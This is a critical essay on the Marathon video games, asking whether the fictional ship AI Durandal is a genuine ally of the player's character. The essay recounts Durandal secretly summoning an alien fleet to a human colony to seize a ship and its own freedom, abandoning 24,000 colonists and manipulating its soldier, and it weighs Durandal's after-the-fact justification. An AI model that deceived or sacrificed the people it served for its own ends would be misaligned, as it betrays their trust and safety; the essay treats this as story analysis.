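Bungie's writers joked about the player's obedience to Durandal. In the fourteenth level of the first game, in the transcript on Marathon's Story Page, Durandal asks, "Why do you always go where I want and do what I say?" It suggests that the officer may be on a "fool's errand" and unable to change course, or may have a violent nature, and then asks, "Do you feel free?" On the next page, it sends the officer to fetch a weapon. A player who tries to leave without it finds a message telling them to go back.

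The player's lack of choice began as a convention, but here the writers are deliberately commenting on it. *Marathon 2* has less of this commentary, though Durandal's last message in the game includes a mock choice. With the planet's sun about to explode, Durandal tells the officer, "You can stay behind to work on your tan", according to the transcript on Marathon's Story Page.

Many fans have a third explanation, that the officer is a military cyborg. Marathon's Story Page's *The 10th military Mjolnir Mark IV cyborg* sets out the evidence. According to Strauss's log, the *Marathon* left Mars with ten cyborgs, but Leela finds only nine among the colonists. In a garbled message in the first game, "Mjolnir Recon number 54" must stop a bomb, which had been the player's job. In the preview of *Marathon 2*, Durandal asks whether the officer was ever curious about the tenth cyborg and adds, "You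 are right to be curious." Bungie cut those lines too.

The finished game has more hints that the officer is the tenth cyborg, and I think this is probably true. Durandal says that Strauss was scared of the officer, which would be odd if the officer were an ordinary guard. There is also a spoof personal advertisement for a "gullible carbon-based cyborg", less than 20% machine, to teleport around an abandoned desert planet, which roughly matches the plot. One contributor to the site objected that the rebuilt soldiers in the game's history would have more machinery than that, but another answered that much of the rebuilding could have been biological.

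But this doesn't explain the obedience very well. In the game's history, armies made the first such soldiers from the dead and enhanced their brains with chips. The soldiers then killed almost everyone on both sides of the war. Nothing in that account suggests that they were good at following orders. If Durandal could control the officer like a machine, it also wouldn't need to argue, flatter or wonder whether the officer trusts it. Fandom's *Mjolnir Recon number 54* points out that the game largely leaves the officer's personality to the player's imagination.

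In one timeline of *Marathon Infinity*, the officer obeys Tycho, which suggests that they may not be loyal to Durandal in particular. Durandal never takes the officer away from Tau Ceti in this timeline and, according to a fan timeline on Marathon's Story Page, the Pfhor capture them instead. Tycho wakes the officer, addresses them as "conditioned unit 7" in a message on the same site, and starts giving orders. Its methods resemble Durandal's. In the site's *Rise Robot Rise* page, it hands out weapons with the words "I have some more toys for you". In the site's *Confound Delivery* page, it jokes about adding the officer to "the next round of scheduled executions", then orders them to help storm Durandal's ship, and they obey.

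So the officer has no fixed loyalty to Durandal. The test doesn't show much more than that, because "conditioned" suggests that the Pfhor have done something to the officer's mind, which could be why the officer obeys Tycho. In *Marathon 2*, nobody has conditioned the officer, as far as the player knows, and the officer works just as hard for Blake and Thoth while Durandal is gone.

Blake is the only one of these commanders who offers the officer a way out. He explains what he needs, admits what he doesn't know and invites the officer to return to Earth with his people, but the player can't accept. Thoth sends the officer to the *Hfarl*, the ship in which Blake's people later escape. According to the closing text, they never ask who killed its crew. The officer almost certainly did, and is still fighting when they leave. Durandal passes on Blake's farewell note, which says "we cannot wait",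 and adds, "You know I'll never let you go."

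## Whether Durandal counts as an ally

An ally of convenience helps you only while your interests coincide, but an ally who cares about you will keep helping even to its own disadvantage. Both behave the same way while their interests match yours, so the most useful evidence about Durandal comes from moments when it could gain by letting people down, or had nothing more to gain from them.

Durandal claims only to be an ally of convenience. In level 2, it tells the officer, "Our means are the same, though we pursue different ends," according to the transcript on Marathon's Story Page. The shared means is a war on Lh'owon. Durandal says it can best help humans by "distracting the Pfhor with a war against the S'pht", who are also its allies. One level later, it presents the same war as the S'pht's rebellion against tyranny.

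### The defence of Tau Ceti

In the prologue to the manual, the officer still thinks of Durandal as "the brains behind the defense" of the *Marathon*. Durandal corrects this in the level 2 message, confessing that it used a long-range message laser to lead the Pfhor to Tau Ceti because it wanted their ship, their technology and freedom. It accepts direct responsibility for the deaths of "all twenty-four thousand colonists", although some colonists are frozen aboard its own ship.

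According to some plot summaries, Tycho reveals that Durandal called the Pfhor and why, but Durandal confesses long before Tycho first writes to the officer. Players of the first game may already have known part of this. In a fan synopsis of that game on Marathon's Story Page, Durandal calls the Pfhor "for unknown reasons", and the sequel adds his motive.

Durandal then argues that it could hardly have served humanity better. The argument has four premises:

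1. The Pfhor would have found humanity sooner or later.
2. It would have been worse if they had found Earth first.
3. The loss of Tau Ceti bought time for Earth.
4. Durandal could have done nothing better for humanity.

Durandal calls a war between Earth and the Pfhor "inevitable", as does Bungie in the manual. But the Pfhor had conquered Lh'owon a thousand years earlier and, as far as anyone in the game knows, had never encountered humans until Durandal signalled to them. According to Fandom, Durandal detected the Pfhor first. If so, they may have been close enough to find the colony themselves, though that could have taken such an old empire centuries.

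An attack on Earth may well have been worse than the one on Tau Ceti. Durandal says that, by Pfhor standards, Earth is poorly defended and has billions of people to enslave. But that is the worst alternative, and if Durandal had kept quiet, the Pfhor might have found neither world for a long time. Finding Tau Ceti probably also helped them find Earth, because they carried off most of the *Marathon*'s computers and recruited Tycho, who must have known where the ship came from.

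Earth did get seventeen years, and Durandal's warning and lessons on missiles helped it use them. It's harder to see how the colonists' deaths contributed to that delay, since nobody in the game reports that sacking the colony slowed the Pfhor. The attack made them stronger in one way. According to the epilogue on Marathon's Story Page, the Pfhor copied Tycho's core between 2795 and 2801 and based their later AIs on the copies. Those AIs helped them delay defeat for more than fifty years.

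The weakest claim is that Durandal could have done nothing better. In level 4, it admits that it "saw the colony was about to be destroyed" before it left. The Pfhor took another three months to arrive, and Durandal never mentions warning the colonists. It couldn't have fitted 24,000 people into a scout ship, but with three months' notice some might have found somewhere to hide. Instead, it left with the officer, who had done more than anyone to beat the first attack.

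Stealing the ship is easier to defend. If Durandal were still stuck opening doors on the *Marathon*, he couldn't have visited Earth or, presumably, taught anyone to build faster-than-light missiles. That might justify luring one Pfhor ship to a colony that could fight it off, but not leaving the colony to face a fleet.

Even if all four premises were true, they would show only that things had turned out well. Helping humanity isn't among the reasons Durandal gives for calling the Pfhor. It mentions that afterwards, in a sentence that starts with "Yet". The warning to Earth counts in its favour, but Durandal gave it after getting the ship it wanted. The officer has to judge whether Durandal would sacrifice people again for something it wanted badly enough. The defence is no reason to think it wouldn't, because if gaining time for billions excuses 24,000 deaths, it could excuse many more.

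The confession itself is more reassuring. Durandal could have hidden its motive but told the officer, the person it most needed. It risked little, though, because the officer had no way to leave.

### What Tycho, Blake and F'tha think

Tycho thinks Durandal was a false saviour. In the Marathon's Story Page transcript of level 16, Tycho writes that Durandal wanted to be "the savior of all S'pht", but "all he did was awaken and destroy their dream". The evidence at that point supported this view. Durandal had spent seventeen years encouraging slaves to hope for freedom, and had just lost the battle on which the rebellion seemed to depend.

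The S'pht were also in more danger than Tycho mentions. The last people to defeat the Pfhor so badly were the Nakh, who rebelled six thousand years ago. The Pfhor blew up the Nakh's suns, and no Nakh survive. If the lost clan hadn't come, the S'pht could have been wiped out too, partly for an ambition Durandal may never have told them about.

But the clan did come, so Tycho was wrong about the dream. Tycho is also poorly placed to criticize anyone else's loyalties. It says it joined the Pfhor because they rebuilt it, whereas the colonists "never did anything but use me", and it complains about chores such as realigning "microwave dish forty-nine". Durandal complains in much the same way about doors. Tycho responded by working for slavers, and it describes recording the colonists' deaths as pulses on its sensors.

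Blake's complaint is narrower and easier to believe. In level 20, according to the transcript on Marathon's Story Page, he tells the officer that many of his people see Durandal's destruction as "a good thing". He says Durandal "carelessly threw us into battle, heedless of the risk to our lives". Blake has seen this himself and has no obvious reason to lie to a soldier who might be loyal to Durandal.

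Blake nevertheless continues Durandal's plan to wake Thoth. Giant Bomb explains that the humans had little chance of surviving otherwise, although there was "no love lost" between them and their former commander. Blake therefore accepts that Durandal may have been right about how to win, but is still glad to be rid of it.

Blake gets people killed too. Emboldened by the officer's early successes, he leads thirty men into an ambush and has to leave some of them trapped when he retreats. But he goes in with them, and he asks the officer to rescue the trapped men, whereas Durandal jokes about colonists not being fireproof after its first ground attack fails.

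F'tha, the enslaved S'pht who writes to the officer in level 5, is prepared to die for the rebellion: "You kill me, but free the unit-whole." This is a strong reply to Tycho, because the Pfhor have forced F'tha into "more powerful (?painful) machines" and F'tha still thinks the risk is worth taking. Durandal says that the enslaved S'pht deliberately fight badly against the officer, which suggests that F'tha isn't alone. The game includes no message from any S'pht who would rather have stayed alive as a slave.

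However, F'tha never mentions Durandal. F'tha praises the officer's deeds and promises that if the officer finds the lost clan, "all S'pht will be your ally". F'tha supports the war and offers the officer an alliance, but this doesn't show that F'tha trusts Durandal, the AI in charge.

### What Durandal thinks of its allies

Durandal can barely tolerate humans but admits to "some strange loyalty" to them. The best evidence for this loyalty is the battle in orbit. According to the level 10 transcript on Marathon's Story Page, Durandal had about twenty hours' warning of the Pfhor fleet and doubted that it could hold the fleet back with one ship, "but I will try". It could presumably have fled, but it stayed, claimed to have destroyed half the fleet, and lost its ship.

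Durandal had its own reason to stay, because it was still searching for the lost clan and thought the answer lay under the Citadel. It was also prepared to leave the humans behind. While they and the S'pht strengthened their base, Durandal wrote that they could hold out for a long time "even if I have to abandon them".

Durandal's clearest expression of sympathy is for Leela. In level 4, after hearing that the Pfhor have taken her apart, it writes, "Leela was so loyal and tried so hard; she deserved better" (transcript on Marathon's Story Page). Durandal gains nothing by saying this. But it had called the Pfhor to Tau Ceti, and in the first game it had sent the S'pht to attack Leela, so it seems able to feel sorry for someone and still sacrifice them.

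### Thoth changes sides

Thoth never claims to be on anybody's side. The unsigned warning in level 21, probably from Durandal, says the mythical Thoth cared about balance, "not the triumph of one over the other". The AI named after him behaves much the same way. When the officer wakes it, Blake's people are close to death, and it sends the officer to save them. It then helps bring back the S'pht'Kr. Once the Pfhor are losing, Durandal reports that Thoth is "now trying to aid the Pfhor", who ignore it.

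Thoth, a S'pht AI, cares only about balance, so it is easier to predict than Durandal. It helps you while you are losing and leaves when you start to win. It is also a worse ally in one way, because it will help the Pfhor, who enslaved the S'pht, if they start to lose. Durandal has selfish reasons for fighting the Pfhor, but it keeps fighting them when they are losing.

Thoth may care about more than balance. Martin, drawing on interpretations by Story Page contributors, reads one of Thoth's messages as a request to get the humans far from Lh'owon before the Pfhor blow up its sun. If that's right, Thoth saw the danger coming and sent the officer to get them a ship. Durandal mentions the explosion to the officer only after Blake's people have gone.

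### How things turned out

| Who | What happened to them | Durandal's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| The Tau Ceti colonists | 24,000 died, and only Blake and his men survived | Called the Pfhor and left before the fleet came |
| Earth | The Pfhor called off their invasion | Warned Earth, taught it to build missiles and helped defeat the fleet |
| The S'pht | Many slaves won their freedom and re-formed the old clans, but the S'pht lost their homeworld | Backed the rebellion and searched for the lost clan |
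| Leela | Ended up free in the computer network of another species, the Vylae | Brought the Pfhor who took Leela apart |
| Durandal | Got hold of a Jjaro warship | Told nobody what it had learned about the Jjaro |

Earth gained the most from the war, but Durandal says in its last message that "man's respite from war means another cataclysmic battle for the S'pht", according to the transcript on Marathon's Story Page. The S'pht distracted the Pfhor from Earth, as Durandal had suggested in level 2, and lost Lh'owon as a result. As with the colonists at Tau Ceti, one people's loss gave another more time, but nobody had asked the colonists, whereas S'pht such as F'tha wanted this fight.

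Durandal also correctly predicted "a battle to topple an empire". In 2881, about seventy years after the fighting on Lh'owon, fleets from Earth and the S'pht'Kr together sacked the Pfhor home system. Durandal had helped make this victory possible, but it apparently didn't fight beside the humans, because the epilogue puts its next contact with them ten thousand years after Lh'owon.

Blake's people owe their escape more to Thoth and the officer, who almost certainly cleared the *Hfarl* of its crew for them, than to Durandal. Durandal complains that they left without thanking it for "saving us from becoming plasma on Tau Ceti", but they were in that danger only because Durandal had called the Pfhor.

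Still, Durandal commanded the largest battleship in the system and could surely have stopped a refuelling ship, but it says it "let him go anyway". This is the best example of Durandal treating people decently once they are no longer useful, though Durandal lost nothing by it. The officer, who was still useful, had to stay. The epilogue doesn't say what became of Durandal's best soldier, and Martin remarks sadly that "we never feature again".

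When Durandal returns to Earth, it outmanoeuvres the human fleet around Pluto and jumps into a low orbit. It has a warship from the most advanced civilisation in the story, but it does no recorded harm with it and offers no help. It says it has come only to make sure that Earth hasn't forgotten it, which suggests that after ten thousand years it still cares what humans think of it.

### Critics, players and designers

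SF Encyclopedia says that Durandal proves to be "the player's only reliable ally" in the first game, but it calls the Durandal of the sequel "a menacing and somewhat unhinged master". Durandal called the Pfhor, but its orders also helped to defeat them, so it could be a reliable ally without being a kind one. The entry is less accurate when it says that Durandal's intention to prevent an invasion of Earth emerges "eventually", because Durandal talks about protecting Earth in level 2. Durandal also has other aims that matter more to it.

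Durandal's own goals can explain nearly everything it does for others, but it may also care about them a little. Some plot summaries say that it doesn't care about freeing the S'pht or protecting humanity. They could be right, but the game's messages don't prove it.

Fandom's page on the character is milder, calling Durandal "not predominantly evil" because it never mistreats humans "without some ulterior motive". This is an odd defence, since the 24,000 colonists died because of an ulterior motive. But it describes an ally of convenience quite well, since such an ally won't hurt you unless doing so is useful.

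The Bullet Points Monthly essay on the 2026 *Marathon* gives the most sympathetic reading, in which Durandal, the supposed villain, starts to sound like a hero, "a righteously indignant service worker" who overthrew its corporate commanders. That description fits an AI that spent centuries opening doors, but it is much harder to reconcile with the deaths at Tau Ceti, because most of the dead were presumably workers too. Blake, for example, had been a mechanical engineer there.

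Durandal's name suggests a tool that somebody else wields. Jason Jones says in a 1999 interview, quoted by ferrex (1999), that the name first belonged to a magic sword in *Minotaur*, an earlier Bungie game, and comes from the *Song of Roland*. In that medieval French poem, the dying knight Roland tries and fails to break his sword to keep it from the enemy. Durandal likewise orders its core destroyed before the Pfhor can take it. Near the end of the game, Durandal says "No one can" as it mocks the idea of Roland breaking it.

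Jones commented on the character more directly in a January 1995 post, before the sequel came out. Godot (2022) quotes the post in *Re*, a reply on the fan forum. Jones calls Durandal's self-awareness "a fluke" and explains that the S'pht tried to copy Durandal's rampancy exactly when they repaired Tycho, who went insane. Jones adds that the first game only hints at what Durandal means to do next.

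Greg Kirkpatrick, who shares the story credit with Jones, told players in 2019 that the writers wanted to keep the story "mysterious and ambiguous", and called this "a cop-out of storytelling" by a 23-year-old who was new to games (Marathon's Story Page, 2019). Kirkpatrick also barely remembered some of the backstory that explained the ambiguous parts, and didn't think anyone had written it down. The writers may never have settled whether Durandal cares about anyone.
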